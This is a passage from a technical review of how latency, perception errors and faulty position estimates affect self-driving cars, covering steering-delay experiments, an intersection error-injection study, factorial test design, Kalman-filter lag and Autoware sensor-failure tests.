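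The same result follows from the delay margin. For a wheelbase of 2.73 m and a speed of 30 km/h, the gains chosen for 0.4 give a crossover frequency of 3.7 radians per second and a phase margin of 71°, so the delay margin is 0.33 s. At 90 km/h, the same steering angle turns the car three times as fast, so the crossover frequency triples and the delay margin falls to 0.11 s. The car travels 2.75 m in that time in both cases. A highway controller would use lower gains to regain some of this margin, but it would correct errors more slowly.

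These limits apply to a straight path. Ji and colleagues also simulated parking with a delay of 0.341 s and a top speed of 4 m/s. The car followed without noticeable error a path whose tightest bend had a radius of 80 m, but with the same gains it overran the edges of its parking space on a path with a bend of 8 m radius. The model also leaves out tire slip, so its predictions are rough at high speeds, especially in racing.

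Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, delayed the camera images of a simulated miniature car by up to 300 ms, and the car never left its route. The speed rule explains this result, which otherwise looks surprisingly good. The car drove at 0.15 m/s, so it moved only 4.5 cm during the longest delay, about a fifth of its wheelbase. A full-size car with a 2.8 m wheelbase covers the same fraction in about 65 ms at 30 km/h. Couto and colleagues warn that their margin applies only to the speed they tested. Even at that speed, the average cross-track error on a route with two consecutive turns rose from 2.5 cm to 11–12 cm once the delay exceeded 150 ms.

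### Camera-based steering at 30 km/h

In their 2026 study of remote driving, Khalil and Kwon ran the steering software on a separate computer, which received video from a simulated car in CARLA and sent commands back over Wi-Fi. No human took part. The software found the lane markings in each image, converted them to a view from above, and steered toward a point ahead on the center line. It aimed for a steady 30 km/h, and its settings stayed the same throughout.

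A network tool delayed the video, the commands or both by a fixed amount. The car drove three routes with sharp turns and long bends, and a shorter section of each route with the hardest steering. It drove each of these six courses five times at each delay setting, for 30 runs per setting and 180 in total.

| Added video delay | Added command delay | Measured total | Runs completed | Cross-track error |
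|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 71 ms | 30 (100%) | 2.30 m |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 145 ms | 28 (93.3%) | 2.73 m |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 220 ms | 15 (50%) | 3.91 m |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 296 ms | 11 (36.7%) | 9.25 m |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 294 ms | 9 (30%) | 4.64 m |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 395 ms | 3 (10%) | 13.15 m |

The measured total is the sum of the median video and command delays, excluding the software's image-processing time. The cross-track error is reported as the 95th percentile, the value it stayed below 95 percent of the time.

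Before Khalil and Kwon added any delay, the video already took about 62 ms to arrive and the commands took 8 to 10 ms. The setting labeled 150 ms therefore had a total delay of about 220 ms, during which the car traveled 1.8 m. A delay budget has to include this built-in delay.

The range quoted earlier for this study comes from the paper's abstract, which puts the fall in completions from 100 percent to below half between 150 and 225 ms of video delay. That range is too optimistic if an engineer takes it to mean delay that can be added to a working system, because half the runs had already failed with 150 ms added. The steepest fall, from 28 completions to 15, came between 75 and 150 ms of added delay. The abstract's range is a better fit for total video delay, which rose from 136 to 211 ms over that steep part of the curve.

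The position of the steep part is also statistically uncertain. If the 30 runs were independent, 15 completions would be compatible with a true completion rate of about 31 to 69 percent. But they were not fully independent, because the same controller repeated the same courses and three of the six courses were parts of the others. Fifteen failures could mean that the car had a 50 percent chance of completing each course, or that three courses were impossible and three were easy. The difference matters for a safety margin because in the second case the road layout would determine whether the car stays in its lane.

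The controller also drove fairly roughly without any added delay. It completed every run, but its collision rate was 0.20 and its 95th-percentile cross-track error was 2.30 m, more than half the width of a typical lane. Khalil and Kwon note that another controller could have a quite different limit. Their tests also had no other traffic, no variation in delay and no lost packets.

### Do late images and late commands make each other worse?

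Khalil and Kwon conclude that command delay compounds the effect of video delay. Adding 75 ms of command delay to 150 ms of video delay reduced completions from 15 to 9. They explain on the project's web page that late commands make it harder for the car to recover from a deviation.

However, adding the same 75 ms to the video instead reduced completions from 15 to 11. The measured total delay differed by only 2 ms between adding the 75 ms to the video and adding it to the commands, and a difference of two completions in 30 is well within chance. Across all six settings, completions fell as the total delay rose, whether the delay was in the video or in the commands. Control theory predicts this for a linear loop, and the results don't suggest a special interaction between the two delays.

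The two delays can still be much more harmful together than apart, because completions fall steeply in the middle of the curve. The first 75 ms of added video delay reduced the number of completed runs by two, and the next 75 ms reduced it by thirteen. If 75 ms of command delay alone is as mild as 75 ms of video delay, an engineer who tests each separately will find both nearly harmless, yet together they would add up to 150 ms and stop about half the runs. A single limit on total delay would prevent this mistake, but if the delays interacted rather than simply adding, engineers would have to test every combination.

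Khalil and Kwon's design cannot rule out a modest interaction between the two delays. They did not test command delay on its own, and no setting with video delay alone matched the 325 ms they added in the longest test. The software also had a safety function that braked when the images became too old, but it did not check the age of the commands. This difference could make one delay more dangerous than the other in practice, even if the two are equivalent in a linear loop.

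### Tracking errors among the surviving runs

The cross-track errors in the table do not rise steadily. The error was 9.25 m with 225 ms of video delay, but only 4.64 m with 150 ms of video delay and 75 ms of command delay, even though the total delay was the same and slightly fewer runs finished in the second case.

Khalil and Kwon calculated the error only from runs that finished without a collision, so that runs cut short would not distort it. This creates survivorship bias, because excluding the worst runs makes the average look better. Suppose five of ten runs have an error of 2 m and the other five have an error of 6 m, for an average of 4 m. With a longer delay, the good runs worsen to 3 m and the bad ones crash. The reported average falls from 4 m to 3 m even though every run got worse.

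Khalil and Kwon attribute the low figure of 4.64 m to this bias. The bias is probably only part of the explanation, because about as many runs survived at 225 ms of video delay, where the error was twice as large. The surviving runs may have followed different courses, and with so few of them, one bad run can shift the result by meters.

The count of lane departures can also mislead. It includes all runs, but a car that crashes early has less time to leave its lane. The average fell from 22.13 departures per run at 225 ms of video delay to 16.83 after Khalil and Kwon added 100 ms of command delay, while the number of completed runs fell from 11 to 3. Dividing by the distance driven would correct for this. A simple remedy for cross-track error is to rank every failed run as worse than any completed one and report the median. At 225 ms, the median run is then a failure, which an average over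 completed runs would not show.

### A learned driver with late commands

Weng and Yun tested four versions of a driving network, which combined two training methods with two image sizes. At each delay, each version made twelve runs, driving two routes in each town once without traffic, once with light traffic and once with heavy traffic.

In the sharp drop described earlier, the four versions went from completing eleven or twelve of twelve runs at delays of up to 100 ms to completing at most one at 200 ms. A drop this large in all four versions cannot be chance, but twelve runs are too few to certify a delay as safe. Even a version that completes all twelve could have a true failure rate of up to 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

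The completion rate also worsens only at longer delays than other measures do. With full-size images, one version completed eleven runs at 100 ms and again at 150 ms, but the number of runs with a collision rose from one to seven, and the average number of lane crossings rose from 9.84 to 66.5. Judged by collisions, this version's limit is clearly below 150 ms, even though the completion rate alone would make that delay look acceptable.

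### Separating late commands from infrequent ones

Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between decisions when they tested longer delays, so their car drove on older images than the delay alone suggests. The car applies each command after a delay D and keeps it for an interval T, until the next command replaces it. The current command is therefore based on an image between D and D + T old, with an average age of D + T/2. With a delay of 200 ms, the average age would be 225 ms if the car made a decision every 50 ms, but it was 300 ms in the test, where the car made one every 200 ms. Only the step from 0 to 50 ms changed the delay without changing the interval, and those delays are well below the range where the sharp drop occurs.

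Wang and colleagues used the same design in their delay test of SWIFT, so at a delay of 1,000 ms their car made one decision per second and drove using images that were one to two seconds old. Their comparison of 0 and 100 ms isolates the effect of delay better, because the system makes ten decisions per second in both cases. In all three repetitions of the test, slightly fewer runs succeeded at 100 ms than at 0 ms, so the delay alone did measurable but limited harm.

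Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, fixed the delay at 0.1 s and reduced how often the network processed new images, on 52 difficult CARLA routes. When the car held each command until the next image was ready, its driving collapsed at five images per second. In another version, a small control network updated the steering and speed commands 20 times a second, using the car's latest speed and rate of rotation and an estimate of how far it had moved since the last image. This version's driving score hardly changed at five images per second, and its cross-track error grew only slowly.

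Both versions used equally old images, so the age of the images alone did not cause the collapse. Lane markings do not move, so software that tracks how far the car has traveled since the image was taken can calculate where they are now relative to the car. Kharwar's filter compensates for the age of a satellite fix in the same way. The method helps less with a pedestrian who has started walking since the image was taken, because the car's own motion sensors do not measure the pedestrian's movement.

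*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If a car holds its last command, errors build up uncorrected until the next command arrives. If it instead follows its last planned path using fresh measurements of its own motion, the harm is at most proportional to how out of date the plan is, provided the path-following controller is stable.

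Huang and colleagues also checked the effect of computing delay on a full-size vehicle. They measured the onboard delay from camera image to finished plan and rejected any model whose 95th-percentile delay exceeded a preset limit. This excluded the two models with the highest benchmark scores, and neither completed a trip when the researchers tried them anyway. The model they selected passed four of five trips. The test was small, but it shows that the problem also occurs on real vehicles.

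A low decision rate harms some driving systems more than others. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) compared three driving networks in a simulator that kept running while they computed. The overall driving score rose by only 20.33 percent between 1 and 20 frames per second, and the lightest network was the least sensitive. SWIFT's driving score, by contrast, fell from 80.3 without added delay to 11.3 at one decision per second.

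A real car's steering adds its own delay. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose vision-language models, which take in images and text, drove a Toyota Corolla. With Astra, an OpenAI model, the car typically moved about 4 m, more than its wheelbase, between the last image and the time it accepted the next command. A model can avoid driving on old images by stopping the car while it computes the next command, but the Corolla's power steering turns the wheels only once the car is rolling. A steering change took 4.0 s to reach 90 percent of its final value from a standstill, compared with 1.9 s when the car was already moving.

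### Image detail against delay

A network can respond sooner if it processes smaller images, but it may then miss small objects. The computation grows roughly with the number of pixels, and reducing each side of an image to 75 percent leaves 56 percent of the pixels. Weng and Yun therefore paired small images with a shorter delay and full-size images with a longer one. They also tested a version that normally used small images, switched to full-size ones when the car was within 5 m of a traffic light, and switched back once the car was more than 15 m away.

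| Images | Delay | Red lights run, total | Lane crossings, average | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 ms | 42 | 6.67 | 2 of 12 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 15 | 5.50 | 0 of 12 |
| Full-size | 100 ms | 14 | 9.84 | 1 of 12 |
| Small | 100 ms | 43 | 11.25 | 3 of 12 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 17 | 10.84 | 0 of 12 |
| Full-size | 150 ms | 18 | 66.50 | 7 of 12 |

The number of red lights the car ran depended almost entirely on image size, while lane crossings depended mainly on the delay. With small images, the car ran about as many red lights at a delay of 100 ms as at 50 ms, and with full-size images the number rose only from 14 to 18 between 100 and 150 ms. Lane markings are large enough to recognize in a coarse image, but the car has to respond to them quickly. A traffic light is small in the image, so recognizing it correctly matters more than a further 50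 ms of delay.

The switching version used this difference to run about as few red lights as the full-size version, with fewer lane crossings. It also had fewer lane crossings and collisions than the small-image version, but twelve runs are too few to be sure of differences this small. The simulator supplied the locations of the traffic lights, which Weng and Yun suggest a real car could get from a map. A car braking at 6 m/s² can stop within 5 m only from speeds below about 28 km/h, so it would have to switch earlier on faster roads.

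### Delays that vary

These experiments used constant delays, but real delays fluctuate. On the physical version of the miniature car, Couto and colleagues measured a median of 59.5 ms between taking an image and changing the motor power, but one frame in twenty took more than 118.7 ms and the slowest took 308.1 ms. The neural network accounted for only 2.5 ms of the median. Most of the long waits came from the Wi-Fi link that carried the commands. Couto and colleagues therefore advise comparing a measured delay limit with the slowest cycles, not the median.

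Software can compensate for a varying delay if it can measure the current delay. In *PLM-Net*, Khalil and Kwon left an existing steering network unchanged and added a second network that predicts the steering angle the car will need after each of several fixed delays. As the car drives, the software measures the actual delay and interpolates between the predictions. In simulation at constant speed, this reduced the average steering error by up to 62 percent for constant delays and up to 78 percent for varying ones. These reductions in steering angle error do not translate directly into distance from the lane edge.

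Engineers can also choose the controller's gains to account for variation in the delay. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Network-Induced Delays on Autonomous Vehicle Steering Stability*, simulated a car that receives its steering information over a network. Designing the controller for a realistic varying delay instead of the average delay reduced the sideways error by more than 54 percent and let the car settle ten times as fast. When the network lost many packets, the car kept oscillating because too little new information reached the controller.

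## Wrong positions, missed vehicles and late perception at an intersection

To cross a road without traffic lights, a car has to predict when other vehicles will arrive, choose a gap between them and reach it on time. If the software has the wrong positions for those vehicles, it may aim for a gap that isn't there. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues measured the harm from such errors in 18,356 simulated crossings in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The results below come from the journal version, published in November 2026, whose conclusions differ from those of the first preprint.

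### Injecting errors at the output of perception

Nascimento and colleagues altered the list of nearby objects and their positions that perception produced, just before the control software received it. They could move, add or delete vehicles in the list, or delay their appearance, without simulating the camera fault, lidar fault or faulty message from another vehicle that could cause such errors.

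Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) had already injected errors at this point in *PEM*. An earlier paper, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), explains that simulating raw sensor signals instead takes so much computation that it is hard to test a complete driving stack in real time. The drawback of injecting errors is that the experimenter has to decide which errors perception would make. Piazzoni and colleagues estimated theirs from a public collection of recorded drives. Nascimento and colleagues chose a range of error sizes themselves, so their experiment, like tests with Possenti and colleagues' toolkit, cannot show how often a real car would encounter each error.

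The method also covers the modest, lasting position errors that Gan and colleagues could have missed in Autoware.

### One crossing and six kinds of error

In the simulation, five vehicles with the right of way start about 270 m from the intersection on a one-way street and accelerate to at most 54 km/h. The self-driving car starts 250 m away on the other road. Its control software predicts gaps in traffic when the intersection will be empty and discards any of these gaps that the car cannot reach without exceeding the speed limit. It then sets the throttle and brake so that the car arrives in the middle of the nearest remaining gap. A run ends when the car crosses, collides, or stops for good because it cannot find a gap.

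The baseline was 8,695 runs with ordinary sensor error and no injected errors. In the other 9,661 runs, the researchers injected one of six types of error.

| Error | What the injector did | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | Multiplied every vehicle's distance to the intersection by the same factor | Random factor from 0 to 2 |
| Angular error | Rotated the detected positions around the car | 5°, 10°, 20° or 25°, left or right |
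| Phantom vehicle | Added a vehicle that did not exist | Linked to the first, second or third vehicle |
| Missed vehicle | Deleted a real vehicle | First, second or third vehicle |
| Blind region | Deleted all vehicles in a sector to the left | 40°, 50° or 60° wide |
| Delay | Froze the list, then replayed the stored data in order | About 0.29 or 0.58 s |

These settings differ in severity. A 25° rotation displaces a vehicle 100 m away by 43 m, while a 0.58 s delay displaces a vehicle at top speed by only 8.7 m. Any ranking of the six error types therefore depends partly on the sizes the researchers chose.

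In half of the test conditions, the injector decided at random in every control cycle, about 69 times a second, whether to apply the error. The probability was 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent, depending on the condition. Nascimento and colleagues call these errors intermittent. In the conditions they call "permanent", the injector decided once at the start, with the same probabilities, whether to apply the error for the whole run. The five probabilities average 18 percent, so about four in five "permanent" runs contained no injected error.

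### Which errors led to collisions

Turning on the injector multiplied the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one) by 3.09. The published regression figures imply that the car collided in about 1.3 percent of baseline runs and 3.9 percent of runs with the injector on. Because collisions were this rare, the odds ratios are close to ratios of collision rates.

| Error | Collision odds relative to baseline | 95% confidence interval | Fall in mean minimum distance |
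|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 | 1.85 m |
| Angular error | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 | 1.60 m |
| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 | 1.11 m |
| Position error | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 | 1.52 m |

The two most dangerous errors both delete vehicles, which can make an occupied stretch of road look like a gap. A phantom vehicle can also lead the software to give up a good gap and aim for a worse one, although it might be expected to make the car more cautious. If a phantom makes the car stop permanently, the run counts as collision-free, so the table may understate how much phantoms disrupt driving. Nascimento and colleagues propose that future tests also report unsuccessful crossings.

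Several of these averages combine settings with very different effects. The average of 2.52 for rotations, for example, describes neither direction well. Rotations to the right raised the collision odds to 1.28 times the baseline at 5°, 4.14 at 10°, 5.27 at 20° and 7.23 at 25°, although the increase at 5° was not statistically significant. No rotation to the left changed the odds significantly. All the traffic came from the left, and Nascimento and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the layout of the intersection.

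The longer of the two delays, 0.58 s, tripled the odds of a collision. With the shorter one, 0.29 s, the odds were 0.65 times the baseline, but the confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 1.55, so the result is compatible with a 55 percent increase. It doesn't show that a 0.29 s delay is safe for this crossing, especially since many of the runs contained little or no delay.

For blind regions, the odds ratio was 3.43 at a width of 40°, 6.12 at 50° and 5.28 at 60°. The confidence intervals overlap, so the peak at 50° may be due to chance. The injector also varied the region's position, placing its center at random between straight ahead and directly left.

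Errors in which the first crossing vehicle was missed or phantom multiplied the odds by 6.09. The same errors multiplied the odds by 5.00 for the second vehicle and reduced them to 0.24 times the baseline for the third. The effect of an error depends on whether the vehicle would have been in the way. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, build this into their risk model, in which an accident can happen only while a hazard is present and some hazards the car overlooks resolve themselves.

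It is less likely that errors about the third vehicle made the crossing safer. The reported figures imply about three collisions in nearly 1,000 runs, compared with about 12 at the baseline rate. The p-value was 0.014, but Nascimento and colleagues compared 17 settings with the baseline, and one result this extreme can easily arise by chance among that many comparisons.

### How often and how long the errors lasted

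The collision odds rose steeply with the probability of activation:

| Probability of activation | Collision odds relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.36 |
| 25% | 3.47 |
| 50% | 8.53 |

Nascimento and colleagues suggest that rare errors may make the car more cautious, but the reduction at 1 percent was not statistically significant.

Permanent errors multiplied the odds by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. On average, both kinds were active for the same share of driving time, because an error present in 10 percent of cycles lasts as long in total as one present throughout 10 percent of runs. Concentrating the errors in a few runs therefore caused more collisions than scattering them over many. This fits the earlier finding that fresh data soon correct a brief error. Software that keeps tracking a vehicle for a few tenths of a second after it disappears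 from the data would probably compensate for even more of the intermittent deletions.

The ratio of 3.86 greatly understates the danger of a permanent error. It implies a collision rate of about 4.8 percent across all the runs labeled permanent. If the 82 percent of these runs that contained no error had the baseline rate of 1.3 percent, the car must have collided in about 20 percent of the rest, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 20. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the error was actually active, which would make this correction unnecessary.

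Even corrected ratios would apply only to this intersection and this control software. The software chooses gaps by a simple rule, and a planner that kept more distance or approached more slowly could tolerate larger errors. Nascimento and colleagues expect their method, but not the sizes of the effects, to carry over to other systems.

### Why a gap can shrink without more collisions

Nascimento and colleagues also recorded the smallest distance between the car and the nearest crossing vehicle in each run. The average fell from 8.62 m in the baseline to 7.02 m with the injector on. Position errors reduced this distance by 1.52 m without a statistically significant increase in collisions.

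These two results are compatible. The car aims for the middle of a gap, so a small mistake uses up spare room before it causes a crash. If crossing traffic moves at 15 m/s and the car arrives 0.1 s too early or too late, the nearer vehicle is 1.5 m closer than intended, but most crossings have more than 1.5 m to spare.

The position error in this experiment also shrinks as a vehicle approaches. With a factor of 1.2, the software places a vehicle 20 m too far back when the vehicle is 100 m from the intersection, and 1 m too far back when it is 5 m away. The car can use the better estimates to adjust its speed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this kind of replanning in closed-loop tests.

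A steady proportional error in position may leave the predicted arrival time unchanged, because the control software receives positions and may have to calculate speeds from successive ones. With a 20% error, a vehicle 100 m away at 15 m/s would then appear to be 120 m away at 18 m/s, and the predicted arrival would still be in 6.7 s. A constant offset of 20 m would leave the calculated speed at 15 m/s, so the predicted arrival would change to 8 s. The weak effect on collisions is therefore poor evidence that position errors in general are harmless.

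There were also too few collisions to detect a moderate effect. The figures imply about nine collisions in nearly 500 runs with position errors, compared with about six expected at the baseline rate. That result is compatible with a doubling of the true odds. Minimum distance is more informative in such a small sample because every run contributes a measurement, including the many that end safely. It can therefore show a loss of safety margin when there are too few collisions to detect one.

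In simulations reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead temporarily disappeared from the car's perception. In highway driving, disappearances of more than 0.4 s led to collisions in 27.3 percent of runs. The control software treated the returning vehicle as newly detected, and braking began 0.6 s later on average than without the fault. Collisions were less frequent in stop-and-go traffic, but the share of runs in which the gap shrank below 1 m rose from 2.3 to 34.6 percent, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed much of the fault's effect.

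### A fall in distance that the errors cannot explain

The distance results from the intersection have a serious problem. With an activation probability of 1 percent, nearly all the runs labeled permanent contained no injected error, yet the mean minimum distance fell by 1.62 m, slightly more than the 1.52 m at 25 percent.

Across all the permanent conditions, the mean fell by 1.73 m. If the whole fall came from the 18 percent of runs that contained an error, the distance in those runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 m on average, which is impossible because the baseline distance was 8.62 m. Something else must have differed between the baseline runs and the runs with the injector on.

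The published results don't identify the cause. The injection code may have slowed the control loop, or the computer may have been running under different conditions. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends running the test conditions in shuffled order, so that changes in temperature or background load don't affect one group more than another. Another check would be to run the injector with an activation probability of zero. If the distance still fell, the injected errors could not be the cause.

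Comparing the injected runs with one another avoids part of this problem, since any effect of turning on the injector should be present in all of them. As the activation probability rose from 1 to 50 percent, the mean distance fell by only another 0.15 m, while the odds ratio for collisions rose from 0.64 to 8.53. Collisions in this experiment therefore responded much more clearly to the errors than minimum distance did. The 1.52 m reduction for position errors is weak evidence of lost safety margin, because the distance fell by about as much when errors were rare. The collision results are more credible, because the odds stayed near the baseline when errors were rare and rose as they became frequent.

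### Testing errors one at a time and together

Nascimento and colleagues used one error type per run, so their results cannot show whether a delay makes a position error more dangerous. Changing one thing at a time is common because it makes each effect easy to interpret. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) also does this in tests of a simulated car approaching a stop sign.

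A factorial design tests the factors in combination as well. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, compare the two approaches in a paper on the safety methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams. Their constructed example asks how four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle. They generated the data from a known formula:

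y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

Each x is −1 at the factor's low setting and +1 at its high setting. The variable x₂ stands for the angle of the other vehicle, and x₃ stands for the speed of the car carrying the sensor. The formula leaves out the fourth factor, rain, which has no effect.

At low speed, x₃ is −1, so the two terms containing x₂ cancel and the angle has no effect. At high speed the two terms add, and changing the other vehicle's angle from the low to the high setting reduces y by 8. The one-at-a-time design varied the angle only at low speed, so its 100 runs did not reveal this effect. The factorial design tested all 16 combinations six times each, for a total of 96 runs. It revealed the interaction and gave confidence intervals about a third narrower.

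The smallest factorial design for the intersection would combine two errors. The following collision rates are invented, with 1,000 runs in each cell:

| | No position error | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| **No delay** | 1% | 2% |
| **Delay** | 3% | 8% |

The position error alone adds one percentage point to the baseline collision rate, and the delay alone adds two. If the effects added, the car would collide in 4 percent of runs with both errors. The invented rate is 8 percent, 4 points higher. The 95 percent margin of error on this difference is about 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

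The conclusion changes if one expects the effects to multiply. The position error doubles the collision rate and the delay triples it, so together they would produce a rate of about 6 percent. With this number of runs, the observed 8 percent is not clearly higher than that. Logistic regression, the method Nascimento and colleagues used for collisions, tests whether the combined effect on the odds differs from the product of the separate effects. An engineer who has added up separately measured risks needs to compare the 8 percent with the 4 percent that addition predicts.

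Collision rates can compound in this way even when the errors, measured in meters, simply add. Suppose the position error places crossing vehicles 5 m too far back. At 15 m/s, a delay of 0.3 s places them another 4.5 m back. A 7 m margin covers either error alone, but not the combined 9.5 m. Khalil and Kwon's steering results had a similar pattern, with two mild delays adding up to one in the steep part of the curve.

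Measuring such an effect requires both errors to be present in every run that is supposed to contain them. If each were active in a random 18 percent of runs, only about 3 percent would contain both. The number of runs matters too, because with 50 per cell, about as many as Nascimento and colleagues made for each injected condition, the margin of error in the invented example would be about 10 percentage points. Krishnamachari also recommends repeating the same simulated traffic in every cell, so that differences in traffic do not obscure the effect of the errors.

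Extending the design to all six error types would produce 64 on/off combinations, and spreading the original 9,661 injected runs across them would give only about 150 runs each. But to study one pair of errors, an analyst could pool the runs across the other four types, leaving about 2,400 for each of the pair's four on/off combinations. The individual errors would need to be small, because a typical run would contain three of them and large errors could cause a crash almost every time. Some combinations would also make no sense, since the injector cannot displace a vehicle it has deleted.

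Werling and colleagues describe ways to choose a smaller set of combinations, assuming that single factors and pairs usually matter much more than combinations of three or more. Dropping the pairs as well would be risky. In *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020), every radar setting strongly affected how software grouped the radar detections when combined with other settings. That test did not include driving, so it cannot show which pairs would cause a collision at an intersection.

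## Faulty or late position estimates: Autoware and a racing car

If a car's position estimate is wrong, so is its estimated distance to anything it locates only from the map, such as the edge of its lane or the start of the next bend. Self-driving software therefore combines several sources of position data. The harm from a faulty or late source depends on how much weight the software gives it and whether another source can replace it.

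### How a localization filter works

The filter that estimates the car's position alternates between prediction and correction. To predict, it moves its last estimate forward, typically about 100 times a second, using readings from an inertial measurement unit and often wheel speeds. The unit's gyroscopes measure how fast the car rotates, and its accelerometers measure the car's acceleration. Small errors build up quickly. In an example from Kharwar, a constant gyroscope error of 0.008 radians per second turned the estimated heading by 55° in two minutes.

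The filter corrects its prediction using position measurements that do not depend on its earlier estimates. Satellite positioning provides these several times a second. Lidar can provide another through map matching, in which the software shifts and rotates the latest scan until it fits a stored three-dimensional map. The best fit gives the car's position and heading. Map matching works well among buildings but less well on open highways and in tunnels, which have few distinctive shapes. Snow and roadworks can also cause matching errors.

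The usual method for combining these sources, the Kalman filter, weighs each one by its expected error. For position along a single line, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P/(P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its standard error) and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the prediction has a standard error of 0.5 m. A satellite fix with a stated error of 3 m gets a weight K of 0.25/9.25, or about 3 percent, while a lidar match with an error of 0.1 m gets 96 percent. After the lidar match, the estimate itself has an error of only about 0.1 m, so the next satellite fix gets a weight of about 0.1 percent. Even if that fix is 22 m off, it moves the estimate by only about 2 cm.

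These weights are reliable only if the stated errors are accurate. Most filters therefore have a gate, which discards any measurement that differs from the prediction by much more than P and R make plausible. Kharwar's tests on recordings from a campus robot show how a gate can fail. A widely used filter, robot_localization, used the receiver's stated error of 3 m, so it rejected many fixes that were poor but still useful. On one recording it drifted by about 32 m per kilometer. Kharwar's filter raises R when the fixes scatter more than the receiver's stated error implies, and it was more accurate on ten of the twelve recordings.

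On one of the other two, the robot lost its satellite signal for 211 s. Kharwar's filter relaxed its gate to accept the returning fixes, but 105 of them, all received within 24 s, were 720 to 840 m from the true position. They pulled the estimate off by about 788 m, and it took up to three minutes to recover. The stricter gate in robot_localization rejected the same fixes.

### Why a late fix becomes a position error

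A satellite fix gives the car's position at the moment of measurement. If the filter treats a late fix as current, the fix is wrong along the direction of travel by

position error = speed × lag

*Robust Dead Reckoning* (2018) found a lag of 130 ms on a road vehicle, which would put a fix 3.25 m behind a car traveling at 25 m/s. The lag was the time shift that best aligned the vehicle's turn rates from satellite data and from inertial sensors over 200 s.

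If late fixes are the filter's only source of position, giving them a low weight does not remove the error. Each fix pulls the estimate slightly toward a point behind the car, and at a steady speed this continues until the estimate trails the car by the speed times the lag. New fixes then match the prediction, so the gate does not reject them. The filter's stated uncertainty also stays low, because a Kalman filter calculates it from expected errors, not actual ones. Frequent, prompt lidar matches would keep pulling the estimate forward and leave only a small part of the error.

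Delama, Hamel and colleagues (2026), in *Galilean State Estimation for Inertial Navigation Systems with Unknown Time Delay*, measured the effect of 90 or 120 ms lags on three flights by small fixed-wing aircraft. A filter that ignored the lag had a typical position error of 2.5 to 2.6 m. Correcting for the lag reduced the error to between 0.5 and 0.6 m. The two longer flights each covered about 4.2 km in two to three minutes, an average of 23 to 35 m/s, so their 90 ms lag should cause an error of about 2.1 to 3.1 m, which fits the measurements. Ignoring the lag also increased the orientation error by 0.7° to 2.1°. The reference positions came from another filter on the aircraft that used additional sensors, so the remaining half-meter errors are approximate.

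The new filter that Delama and colleagues tested estimates the lag during the flight. It cannot do so while the vehicle is stationary or moving in a straight line at constant speed, because a constant lag then looks the same as a constant position error. The same limit applies to a car driving at a steady speed along a straight highway. The lag causes a large position error at highway speed, but satellite and inertial data alone cannot reveal the lag until the car turns, brakes or accelerates.

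If the lag is known, the software can use a late position fix to correct its estimate for the time of measurement, as Kharwar's filter does. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (2017) describes a version in which a second filter does this while the first keeps producing a current estimate. Because the software stores its recent data, it can also handle measurements that arrive out of order.

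Correcting for the average lag does not remove the variation around it. According to Delama and colleagues, commercial receivers typically lag by 50 to 300 ms, and arrival times vary by another 20 to 30 ms. At 25 m/s, an uncorrected 30 ms delay causes a position error of 0.75 m, which is enough to matter when a car has to stop at a line.

### Autoware with failing sensors

In *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, Matos, Durães and Cunha (2025) tested how a full driving stack performs when its position sources fail. They had Autoware drive a van through a town in the CARLA simulator and altered the sensor data before it reached Autoware. The van had lidar, a satellite receiver and an inertial unit. Its camera did not work with the Autoware version they used, so they ignored traffic lights in the tests.

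Each fault began at one of five points on a single route and lasted until the end of the run. The points were a straight road, the approach to a stop sign with another vehicle crossing, a right turn, a crosswalk with a pedestrian, and an intersection where the van had to give way.

In a silent failure, the data stopped. In a severe-noise fault, the injector added random errors larger than the sensor's normal ones. A run succeeded only if the van finished within three minutes without colliding or leaving its lane or route. All 25 runs with normal noise succeeded.

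| Faulty data | Silent failure | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | 5 of 5 runs succeeded | 5 of 5 runs succeeded |
| Accelerometer | 5 of 5 succeeded | 5 of 5 succeeded |
| Orientation from the inertial unit | 5 of 5 succeeded | 5 of 5 succeeded |
| Gyroscope | 5 of 5 succeeded | None of 30 succeeded: 17 collisions, 6 departures from the lane or route, 7 timeouts |
| Lidar | None of 5 succeeded: 5 collisions | None of 5 succeeded: 5 timeouts |

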